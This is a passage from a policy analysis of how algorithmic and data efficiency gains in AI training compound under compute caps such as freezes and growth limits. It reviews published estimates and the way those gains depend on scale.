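In 2020, Amodei's team had put the rate at 1.68-fold a year. Amodei thought progress had sped up since then, and added that the old figure left out efficiency and hardware, which suggests that the fourfold guess includes them. If so, the guess partly describes what a dollar buys. Dividing it by the 1.49-fold yearly improvement in chips that Epoch AI reports leaves about 2.7-fold for algorithms and data.

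Amodei also observed that companies put such savings into training smarter models instead of spending less. A developer at the compute cap would have the same incentive.

### An experiment with old and new data

The estimates discussed so far rely on models that companies happened to release. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained their own. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public data set and a published model recipe, which covers the architecture and training settings such as the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters). The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2.

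The earliest data set, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, Ultra-FineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole internet and uses a classifier to select the text most likely to improve a model.

Patel and Han then trained models using combinations of recipes and data sets from different years, such as an old recipe with new data, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. They compared the models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because measuring pretraining loss on any of the data sets would have favoured the models trained on it. Benchmark scores are noisier than loss, so they repeated runs with different random starting points.

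At 10¹⁹ FLOP, changes in data from 2019 to 2025 improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold, and changes in recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Better data helped old recipes about as much as new ones, since a sum of separate effects for recipe and data explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, with data contributing 1.5-fold a year and recipes 1.24-fold.

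Patel and Han could change the methods while compute stayed the same, so this design avoids the main weakness of the threefold figure, which doesn't separate the effects of date and scale. It is therefore closer than the other estimates to the situation of a developer at a fixed compute ceiling. The rate is also much lower, only a little above the 1.58-fold yearly growth in compute that the 0.2 OOMs/year target allows.

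The experiment's weakness is its small scale. Chinchilla, now a modest model, used about 59,000 times as much training compute as the largest of these runs. Patel and Han warn that the gain from data may be smaller in large models. A small model has little capacity, so the quality of its text matters a great deal, while a large model can also learn from mediocre text. Strict filtering may even do harm, because it leaves so little text that the model has to train on it dozens of times.

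For recipes, the error is probably in the opposite direction. Much architecture research has made larger runs possible by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and small experiments don't measure this benefit. The omission matters less under a fixed ceiling, where developers have no use for methods that only permit even larger runs.

The experiment also covered only public methods and pretraining. It did not test synthetic data (text that AI models generate for training), which companies use widely. Patel and Han note that if synthetic data adds little, the main source of pretraining gains could stall, because developers can gain only so much from filtering the same internet data again. They say they have no active reason to expect this.

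### What the headline figures mix together

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the agreement around three- or fourfold a year is an illusion, because the similar numbers have different explanations. He thinks the original threefold estimate largely reflects a few old innovations that became more valuable as models grew, Amodei's guess involves double counting, and the price study's figure comes mostly from distilling ever better large models into small ones. Byrnes, who has no experience training language models, invited corrections and revised the post heavily in February 2026 after receiving them.

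Byrnes's post separates several kinds of progress. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, excluding the transformer itself and well-chosen training settings, amount to less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Better data and methods that let models handle longer texts add to this, though Byrnes could not quantify either. Reasoning and other new abilities also matter, but Byrnes does not think "efficiency" describes them well.

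Engineering work that keeps chips busy can yield only limited gains, because no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity. These gains are also easy to count twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips, and slow connections between them reduce the figure to 40%. If its engineers restore the 60%, the company may record a 1.5-fold gain from algorithms. Multiplying this gain by the growth in training compute counts the same improvement twice, because the larger training run already includes it. Under a cap measured in FLOP, such work makes the permitted run faster and cheaper but doesn't improve the resulting model.

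Byrnes checks the argument against nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training nanochat costs $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. The cost fell 600-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. This could break down into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from engineering, 5-fold from learning algorithms and 8-fold from data.

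Only the last two reduce the FLOP needed for a given performance. Together they give a fortyfold reduction, or 1.7-fold a year, close to the 1.9-fold that Patel and Han later found by experiment. This agreement is limited evidence, because Byrnes chose the four numbers to show that the story was plausible and did not measure them separately. Still, both calculations start from GPT-2, and in both, data accounts for more progress than algorithms.

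Several replies challenged the low figure for learning algorithms. One commenter pointed out that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, on which Byrnes relied, had tested only a handful of innovations, while recent Chinese models use dozens of others. The commenter credited one of these, an optimiser called Muon, with a twofold gain alone. In response, Byrnes raised the estimate, which had been three- to fivefold, to tenfold. A co-author of the paper added that it covers only 2012 to 2023, and that they consider some of the later innovations important.

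Another commenter argued that reasoning training does count as efficiency, because a small model with it can match a much larger model without it. This objection is persuasive for a cap, so 30% a year is too low an estimate of the gains a cap would miss.

Byrnes calculated that Amodei's guess of a fourfold yearly gain would compound to at least several thousandfold over seven years, and found this implausible. A commenter replied that Amodei was describing the rate in 2025, not the average since 2018. Amodei's wording supports the commenter, since he gave 1.68-fold as the earlier estimate and said that progress had probably sped up. His figure may still involve double counting, however, because it seems to include engineering and hardware.

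The remaining estimates of A's growth at the frontier range from about 1.9-fold a year, for pretraining in small models, to six- or ninefold on the Rosetta Stone scale, which captures some post-training gains. The higher figures are more relevant to current models, but they are based on only twelve Llama models and come from years when training compute was growing quickly.

| Estimate | Quantity measured | Period | Yearly factor | Relevance under a cap |
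|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Compute to reach a given pretraining loss | 2012–2023 | About 3 | Frontier and spread, if gains do not depend on scale |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, equation | Compute to reach a given capability | 2023–2025 | 6 (1 to 50); 9 for the most efficient models | Spread; also the frontier, if gains do not depend on scale |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, equation | Capability at constant training compute | 2023–2025 | No factor: 0.3 units a year (0.1 to 0.5) | Frontier |
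| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct comparison | Compute to reach a given capability | 2023–2025 | 10 (2 to 400) | Spread |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct comparison | Capability at constant training compute | 2023–2025 | No factor: 0.4 units a year (0.1 to 1.6) | Frontier |
| MIRI | Least compute to reach a given benchmark score, including distilled models | 2023–2025 | 16 (median) or 57 (weighted) | Spread |
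| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a model at a given score, net of hardware | 2024–2025 | About 3 | Indirect: how much use developers get from a trained model |
| Tadepalli | Pool of inference and training efficiency | Several | 2.5 (1.5 to 7.5) | Indirect: mixes training with use |
| Amodei | Cost of training to a given capability, probably including hardware | 2025 | About 4 | Frontier, after removing the gain from hardware |
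| Patel and Han | Pretraining compute to reach a given score, at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2019–2025 | 1.9, if data and recipes multiply | Frontier, if the result holds in large models |
| Byrnes | Core learning algorithms beyond the transformer | 2018–2026 | About 1.3 | Frontier, but omits data and post-training |

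## How do efficiency gains compound with a capped compute allowance?

The simplest assumption is that the efficiency multiplier, A, grows by the same factor every year, whatever happens to training compute. The effect of a cap is then a matter of compound growth. Suppose the compute used in the largest training run, C, grows by a factor of g each year and A grows by a factor of a. (This a is a yearly gain and has nothing to do with the constant a in the scaling law.) Effective compute is A × C, so it grows by g × a each year, and after t years it is

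E(t) = E₀ × (g × a)^t

E₀ is effective compute at the start. If the starting year is also the reference year for efficiency, then A starts at 1 and E₀ is the number of FLOP in the largest run of that year. The formula describes a developer that always trains at the limit and uses the best methods available.

### Three cases

The widely used estimate is that algorithmic efficiency triples each year (a = 3). Epoch AI reports that training compute grows fivefold a year, so without a cap (g = 5), effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If a cap limits compute growth to 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year (g ≈ 1.58), effective compute grows about 4.75-fold a year. Under a freeze, which caps training runs at the size of today's largest (g = 1), effective compute grows threefold a year.

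| Case | g | Yearly growth in effective compute | Training compute after five years | Effective compute after five years | Time to a 1,000-fold rise in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 5 | 15-fold | 3,125-fold | about 760,000-fold | 2.6 years |
| Growth cap | 1.58 | 4.75-fold | 10-fold | about 2,400-fold | 4.4 years |
| Freeze | 1 | 3-fold | unchanged | 243-fold | 6.3 years |

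The times in the last column are ln 1,000/ln(g × a). If the freeze held every developer to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the compute used to train Grok 4, a run of that size five years later would produce a model that would take 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP to train with today's methods.

Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, made the same kind of projection without a cap. He started from GPT-4 and assumed that training compute doubles every 7 months and efficiency every 8.4 months, which makes g about 3.3 and a about 2.7. By 2030, training compute would be 13,000 times GPT-4's, and effective compute would be 40 million times GPT-4's. Scharre did not expect the trend to last, because a single training run would cost about $50 billion by then.

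His doubt also applies to the no-cap case here. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of current frontier runs at about $500 million. If that cost keeps rising 3.5-fold a year, it will reach $50 billion in less than four years, and Scharre thought private companies could spend no more than tens of billions. Once spending levels off, training compute can grow only as fast as chips improve, about 1.49-fold a year. That is slower than the growth cap permits, so the cap would then add no further delay.

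### How much growth does the cap remove?

Effective compute is the product of training compute and efficiency, so their growth rates in OOMs a year add together. Without a cap, compute contributes 0.70 OOMs a year and efficiency 0.48, for a total of 1.18. The growth cap reduces compute's contribution to 0.20 and the total to 0.68, which removes about 42% of the growth in effective compute. A freeze removes about 59%. Epoch AI's 90% interval for uncapped growth in training compute is four- to sixfold a year, and across that range the growth cap would remove 37% to 46%.

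Halting algorithmic progress instead of compute growth would leave even more growth, 0.70 OOMs a year rather than 0.48. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed something close to this in its "Plan A", which would pause software progress from about 2030 while the world's computing power keeps growing. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the stock of computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought tentatively prefers to start by holding hardware constant and letting software advance slowly, because such a large stock of chips would allow very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. Under either proposal, whichever factor is not halted would keep compounding.

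### The delay

Each tenfold rise in effective compute takes about 10 months without a cap, 18 months under the growth cap and 25 months under a freeze, so the delay is longer for larger rises. A 1,000-fold rise comes 1.9 years later under the growth cap than without a cap, and 3.7 years later under a freeze. For a million-fold rise, the delays are 3.8 and 7.5 years.

The delay looks much longer when only physical compute is counted. According to *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, which assumed in 2023 that compute would otherwise grow by 0.5 OOMs a year, the limit would spread ten years of growth over 25. Adding efficiency gains of 0.48 OOMs a year to both rates shortens the 25 years to about 14.

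The post also describes the target as an "effective moratorium on models exceeding GPT-4 until 2029", the year when the limit reaches GPT-4's training compute. If GPT-4 used the methods of early 2022 and efficiency tripled each year from then on, the largest permitted run would have matched GPT-4's effective compute in early 2024. If GPT-4 instead used the methods of March 2023, when OpenAI released it, the date would be the end of 2024. On either assumption, the moratorium would end at least four years early.

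Adopting the post's schedule now would also suddenly cut training compute, since its limit for 2026 is about 80 times lower than Grok 4's training compute. With efficiency tripling each year, effective compute would return to Grok 4's level in less than three years, but the limit itself would not reach that level until mid-2035.

A delay in effective compute need not mean an equal delay in what models can do. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect the two through the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. They assume that the time horizon, Y, depends only on A × C. Since both compute and time horizons grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they infer a power law:

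log Y = α + γ × log(A × C)

Here α and γ are fitted constants, and this α is unrelated to the one in the scaling law. If the equation is right, models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute should lie on a straight line when both quantities are plotted as logarithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, estimating most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the variation. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and they do not regard the evidence as decisive.

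If the power law holds, a cap slows growth in time horizons by the same ratio as it slows growth in effective compute. Time horizons doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. If a = 3, they would double about every 12 months under the growth cap and every 17 months under a freeze.

The delay also lasts only as long as the cap. Suppose chip production continued on trend during five years of the growth cap, and the cap then collapsed. A developer with enough chips could increase its training compute about 310-fold at once. It would already be using all the efficiency gains of those five years, so its effective compute would jump to the level it would have reached without a cap.

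### Limiting effective compute itself

To hold the growth of effective compute to 1.58-fold a year, g × a must equal 1.58. If a is 3, g must be 1.58/3, or about 0.53, so each year's largest permitted run could use only 53% of the previous year's compute.

Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit would fall to about 2 × 10²⁵ after five years, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-4. After ten years it would be 8 × 10²³, not much more than DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022. The "effective training footprint" in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* implies a schedule of this kind. If the schedule started in 2022, as it does in the post, and included all efficiency gains, the limit for 2026 would be 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, about an eighth of Chinchilla's training compute.

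A regulator would have to set such a schedule without knowing a. If it assumed threefold and the true gain was sixfold, effective compute would grow 3.2-fold a year, twice the intended rate. If the true gain was 1.9-fold, effective compute would not grow. If it was 1.5-fold, the slow end of the range for the threefold estimate, the regulator could meet its goal while letting training compute grow about 6% a year.

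### If the threefold estimate is wrong

Under a cap that developers obey, the rules determine g, so nearly all the uncertainty about effective compute comes from a. Scharre noted in his cost projections that doubling the starting value only doubles the result, while an error in the growth rate compounds every year.

The table repeats the calculation for several values of a. The lowest, 1.5, is again the slow end of the range for the threefold estimate. Patel and Han's experiments with small models give 1.9, and Ho and colleagues' comparison of benchmark scores gives 6. The highest, 10, is the best guess of Anson Ho of Epoch AI.

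| a | Freeze: effective compute after five years | Growth cap: effective compute after five years | Freeze: time to 1,000-fold | Growth cap: time to 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8-fold | 76-fold | 17.0 years | 8.0 years |
| 1.9 | 25-fold | 250-fold | 10.8 years | 6.3 years |
| 3 | 243-fold | 2,400-fold | 6.3 years | 4.4 years |
| 6 | 7,800-fold | 78,000-fold | 3.9 years | 3.1 years |
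| 10 | 100,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | 3.0 years | 2.5 years |

After five years, effective compute is ten times higher under the growth cap than under a freeze, whatever the value of a. Raising a from 1.9 to 10 increases it about 4,000-fold over the same period. A growth cap with a at 1.9 has almost the same effect as a freeze with a at 3, because 1.58 × 1.9 is almost exactly 3. If a is 10, effective compute grows faster under a complete freeze than it would with no cap and a at 1.9.

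Negotiators could therefore spend a long time on details of the cap that matter little compared with the uncertainty in a, the annual efficiency multiplier. Tightening the growth cap from 0.2 to 0.1 orders of magnitude a year would only offset a rise in a from 3 to about 3.8, while Ho's 80% interval for a runs from 2 to 50. Over a five-year freeze on training compute, effective compute would rise 32-fold at the low end of that interval and about 300 million-fold at the high end.

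The higher values probably overstate the risk at the frontier, because they partly reflect catch-up. The table leaves out MIRI's 16- to 60-fold range for the same reason.

This compounding is easy to underestimate. Bengio and colleagues give a range of two- to sixfold a year for efficiency gains, and say that at the upper bound of current estimates, developers could match existing capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. But a sixfold gain each year for four years compounds to about 1,300-fold. A 10- to 100-fold reduction over that period requires yearly gains of only 1.8- to 3.2-fold.

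### What the result depends on

If a stays constant and above 1, a freeze or a growth cap delays when effective compute reaches any given level but doesn't prevent it from getting there. Even with g equal to 1, a^t eventually exceeds any number. To stop effective compute from growing, the limit on training compute would have to shrink each year by at least the factor a. Scharre similarly expected restrictions on access to compute to "slow, but not halt" the spread of AI capabilities.

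The result assumes that efficiency can keep improving indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, a forecasting tool, instead includes a maximum efficiency multiplier, and efficiency growth slows towards zero near that maximum. If such a maximum exists, a freeze on training compute limits effective compute to the frozen amount times the maximum multiplier. A cap on compute growth still leaves effective compute unbounded, because the permitted compute keeps rising.

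Treating a as constant also assumes that the research workforce stays much as it was when the estimates were made. AI systems that do the research could make a far larger. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess of about six orders of magnitude of effective compute gained in the first year after AI fully automates AI research at a company trying to go as fast as possible. The same gain would take more than twelve years under a freeze if efficiency tripled each year.

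Research also uses compute, so a might fall along with g if a cap reduced the compute available for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues build this dependence into their forecasts, in which halving the growth of compute for research and training also halves the growth of time horizons. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett studies 36 innovations and concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

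Finally, the formula treats *a* as independent of the size of the training run. If some of the measured gains appear only in larger runs, a freeze would reduce *a* as well as *g*.

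## Would the gains continue if training runs stopped growing?

The gains would probably continue, but at a lower rate than the headline figures. Some methods save a larger proportion of compute in larger training runs, so the growth of training runs has raised the measured efficiency multiplier, A. A cap on training compute would remove that part of the gain. Nobody has published a measurement of how large this part is for today's leading models.

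A scale-dependent innovation gives a larger gain in larger training runs, while a scale-independent one divides the compute needed by the same factor in every run. Epoch AI's 2026 article on software progress shows both on a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute. A scale-independent innovation shifts the line sideways without changing its slope. A scale-dependent one makes the line steeper, so the gap between the old and new methods widens as compute grows.

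### Two curves with different slopes

The best-studied example is the change from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a transformer compares all the tokens in a passage with one another at once. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues, most of them at MIT, trained both designs at many sizes and fitted a scaling law to each:

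Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Even a perfect model would have a loss of 1.9, and the exponents determine how quickly loss falls toward that value as compute grows. A tenfold increase in compute removes 19% of the transformer's loss above 1.9 but 14% of the LSTM's. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a given transformer.

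| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Loss of both models | Compute the LSTM needs (FLOP) | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 5.4 | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6-fold |
| 10¹⁷ | 4.2 | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 37-fold |
| 10²⁰ | 3.1 | 5 × 10²² | 540-fold |
| 10²³ | 2.5 | 8 × 10²⁶ | 7,900-fold |

Only the first row is within the range of the experiments. The last row extrapolates the LSTM's curve almost ten orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM the team trained, so it illustrates the principle but is not a reliable estimate.

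On these curves the gain rises in proportion to C^0.39, or 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose nobody invents anything after the transformer. If training runs grow fivefold a year, efficiency measured against LSTMs still rises about 1.9-fold a year. It rises 1.2-fold a year if a growth cap holds runs to 0.2 OOMs a year, and not at all under a freeze. The yearly efficiency gain, a, therefore depends partly on g, the growth in training compute.

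The result also depends on the method chosen for comparison. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers, all built the same way. The efficiency of these transformers rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, assuming compute grows 4.2-fold, but does not rise at all relative to an older kind of transformer with a parallel scaling curve. Years of rapid progress relative to an old method therefore don't guarantee any progress relative to the methods developers use now.

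### Small gains in small models

The team began with ablation experiments, which test how much each component of a model contributes. They replaced components of a modern 3.6-million-parameter transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

Most components made little difference. The modern activation function (the step that lets a network represent more than straight-line relationships) reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. The factor was 1.44 for a newer way of encoding each token's position, 1.67 for the Adam optimiser compared with the simpler method it replaced, and 1.87 for changing how and where the model rescales the numbers inside each layer. Different learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5%.

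Multiplying such factors overstates the total. When the team reverted four components at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, compared with the 3.55 times expected from the separate results. For the whole path from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the measured gain was 7.9-fold, while the product of the separate gains was 21.7-fold. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than in a Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. Replacing components one at a time therefore makes each one look more important than it was.

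They then used estimates from other papers for innovations they could not easily test, and put the combined gain from these at less than tenfold. Small models had therefore gained less than 100-fold in efficiency. The estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, which leaves a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

### Two changes that grew with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the missing factor to two changes, one of them the transformer, whose benefits grew with the size of training runs. Later improvements to the transformer hardly affect the slope. The exponent is −0.089 for a transformer with the four older components and −0.093 for the modern one. Replacing the optimiser also left the slope almost unchanged.

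The other is the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data. An earlier rule, which Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020, put most of any extra compute into a larger model. Parameters grew in proportion to C^0.73 and training tokens only to C^0.27, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow about equally. The rules give similar models at around 10¹⁹ FLOP and then diverge, so the Chinchilla rule saves more compute at larger scales. By the paper's formula, it saves almost nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 7-fold at 10²³ and about 18-fold at 10²⁴.

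These savings are much larger than the 1.6-fold saving that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated for PaLM, which is about as large as the largest of those models. The formula assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly, so it may exaggerate what the change saved in practice. It also uses the original Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues later corrected.

The first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes a 6,930-fold gain by 2023 to the two changes and the smaller ones combined. The abstract for its 2026 presentation at ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives the same figure. A revision of the paper lowers it to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. In both versions, scale-dependent changes account for nearly 90% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

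The evidence behind these totals is thin. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, a chip already several generations old. If the true difference between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller than the measured one, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The LSTM's flatter curve could also partly reflect tuning, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. An earlier study of speech models that the paper cites also found a steeper slope for transformers, but another earlier comparison, which included hybrids of the two designs, found little difference.

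The direction of the result seems more certain than its size. The gap between the two designs already widens within the range the team measured, and the small gains in small models come from direct experiments. But the projection stops at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which the paper calls the compute frontier of 2025. That figure comes from a trend line through many notable models, and Grok 4 used about 2,500 times as much compute.

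### The same years at constant compute

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the paper's first version to calculate what the efficiency gains would have been if training runs had never grown. Between 2017 and 2025, the gain along the rising compute frontier was 21,400-fold, or 3.5-fold per year. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout, it would have been 155-fold, or 1.9-fold per year.

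The transformer itself accounts for almost all of the 155-fold gain. Later components add a factor of 1.33, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token, add a factor of two. Together these come to about 2.7-fold in eight years, or 13% a year. This figure leaves out improvements in data, which alone brought 1.5-fold a year in Patel and Han's small models. Without such improvements, a freeze on training compute would nearly halt progress until somebody found a successor to the transformer.

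The twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models is also doubtful. The MIT team took it from earlier papers and treated it as constant. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) finds that the advantage of these models over dense ones, which use all their parameters for every token, grows with compute. Its scaling law predicts a gain of more than sevenfold at 10²² FLOP for a model that activates about 3% of its parameters for each token. To test the law, the researchers fitted it to configurations with gains below sixfold and found that it also predicted the larger gains. The transformer is therefore probably not the last important innovation whose gains grow with scale. If such innovations are common, more of the recent progress came from growing compute than the MIT team estimates.

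Some methods may have the opposite property and become less useful as compute grows. Forethought cites a paper which found that data filtering helps at small scale, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. A freeze would preserve the benefit of such methods.

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train models to reason, is harder to classify. A model has to succeed at some tasks before training can reward its successes, so the method may barely work on models below a certain size. Epoch AI also points to a study in which changes to the training algorithm altered the slope of the learning curve. But nobody has measured how the gain from reasoning training changes with compute. Forethought thinks the gain probably depends strongly on scale but calls the evidence inconclusive.

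Forethought concludes that a hard cap on the size of training runs would work better than previous estimates implied. It discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit runs to 10²⁴ FLOP and ban some algorithmic research, partly on the grounds that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If much of that fall came from larger runs, the case for banning research is weaker.

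### Advances that work at any scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, asked whether language models would keep improving if computing power stopped growing. They distinguished compute-dependent innovations, which help little or do harm until a model is large, from compute-independent innovations, which help at every size. From published results, they estimated that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50 and mixture-of-experts models by a factor of 7 to 11, and they classed both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods for which they found estimates each reduced it by less than a factor of two.

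They then trained small versions of GPT-2 at two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. The gain is the number of steps the plain model took divided by the number the modified model needed to reach the same loss. A value below one means the modification made training less efficient.

| Modification | Classed as | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
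| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The two compute-dependent methods simplify how a transformer compares tokens, which saves memory or computation in large models and with long texts. Both methods harmed the smaller model, but as the researchers expected, the harm almost disappeared in the larger one. Neither method improved the larger model, however, so the experiment did not show that they help at scale.

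The other half of the result fits the classification less well. Sanderson and colleagues report that the three compute-independent methods gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold, but this fell to 1.8-fold when the model roughly doubled in size. The gain should not have fallen so much if the methods help equally at every scale. Two model sizes and one short training run are too little evidence to establish a trend, but the 3.5-fold figure should not be applied to large models.

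It is also a poor guide to the gains possible under a freeze. Developers have long used both layer normalisation, which dates from 2016, and FlashAttention, which dates from 2022, so they could not get those gains again under a cap imposed now. FlashAttention also mainly saves time rather than FLOP. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

Josephson (2025), one of the researchers, estimates in the Epoch AI essay *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. He still argues that "meaningful progress can occur even with fixed hardware". His example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Llama 3.1 405B took 31 million on more powerful chips. DeepSeek trained its model under export controls, but the methods that helped it most were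 compute-dependent.

The example shows that scale dependence would most hurt developers limited to runs much smaller than today's largest, because they could not obtain the gains that larger runs get from the same methods. A developer held at the size of today's largest runs would keep every method that works at that size, and its gains from those methods would only stop growing.

### Correcting a company's own figures

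A leading developer under a cap would already be using transformers, so its progress would depend on how much each year's new methods improve on the previous year's at the permitted run size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains how a company could calculate this. He is interested in whether AI research could become self-sustaining, but the calculation applies equally to a cap.

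In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better one with new methods and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Based on the scaling curve of the 2025 methods, matching the new model with those methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP. Dividing 10²⁶ by 3 × 10²⁵ gives an efficiency gain of about threefold. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains at AI companies come from calculations of this kind.

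If compute had stayed constant, the company could not have done the larger training run. Davidson therefore proposes testing the 2026 methods with 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as in 2025. This gives a weaker model, which the 2025 methods could match with, say, 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the gain is 2.5-fold.

Davidson thinks the bias is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and training compute grows little in that time. Frequent measurement also means comparing recent models with each other. When both are transformers, the estimate leaves out the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM, which an estimate going back to 2012 includes in full.

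The fitted curves for LSTMs and transformers allow a rough check of this argument. If the advantage of a year's new methods grew with scale as quickly as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, tripling the size of the training run would inflate the measured gain by a factor of 1.5. The threefold gain in Davidson's example (3.3 before rounding) would then shrink to 2.2. If training compute grew fivefold in a year, the factor would be 1.9, and a measured threefold gain would shrink to 1.6. Few years are likely to bring a change as large as the transformer, so the usual correction should be smaller.

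A bias that is small in one year compounds over the life of a cap. Over five years, annual gains of 3.3-fold multiply efficiency by about 410, gains of 2.5-fold by about 98, and gains of 1.6-fold by about 10. Measuring more often does not remove this problem, because a company that measures every three months has to multiply four slightly inflated gains to get a yearly figure.

Davidson's correction also covers only the first year of a freeze. In Forethought's account, each scale of compute has its own pool of useful methods, which researchers gradually exhaust. Larger training runs open new pools. Under a freeze, researchers would keep searching the same pool, so the gains might dwindle even if the first year looked normal. Forethought adds that the pool at a given scale could be richer than earlier ones, in which case progress at constant compute might be faster than the past suggests.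 Few developers have trained models at 10²⁶ FLOP or above, so a cap at that level would leave them working at a scale they have hardly explored.

### The missing measurement

No public study has compared methods from successive years at a fixed compute budget near the frontier. Ho, Denain and colleagues held the slope between capability and compute constant in their main analysis, but they acknowledge in an appendix that if the slope changed, the gain would depend on scale. Their direct comparisons did show faster progress in the largest runs, as expected if the gain depends on scale, but that result is based on only three models.

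Recent history hints that the gains might continue under a cap. In a February 2026 Epoch AI article, Anson Ho wrote that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is a more plausible explanation than scale-dependent innovations. He accepts that scale dependence matters, but is wary of relying on one paper that extrapolates across five orders of magnitude and mostly leaves out data and post-training. If he is right about that year, it resembled a mild cap, and progress continued. But an actual cap might also restrict the experiments and supporting models that made the improvement possible.

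On this evidence, the multiplier would very likely keep growing for at least the first years of a freeze. Losing scale-dependent gains might reduce its yearly growth factor, estimated at 3, to between 1.6 and just under 3. Under the 0.2 OOMs/year target, training runs would still grow, so the factor would fall less, to between 1.9 and just under 3. These ranges assume that the estimate of 3 is otherwise correct and that no year's methods depend on scale more strongly than the transformer did.

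A better estimate would require training models with both old and new methods at several fixed compute budgets, such as 10²³, 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. If the new methods saved the same proportion of compute at each budget, a freeze would not reduce their benefit. If the saving grew with the budget, the results would show how much of the measured progress depends on larger training runs. Patel and Han's experiment follows much of this design, but its largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP. The comparison would also have to include each year's data and post-training, because these may now supply most of the gains.

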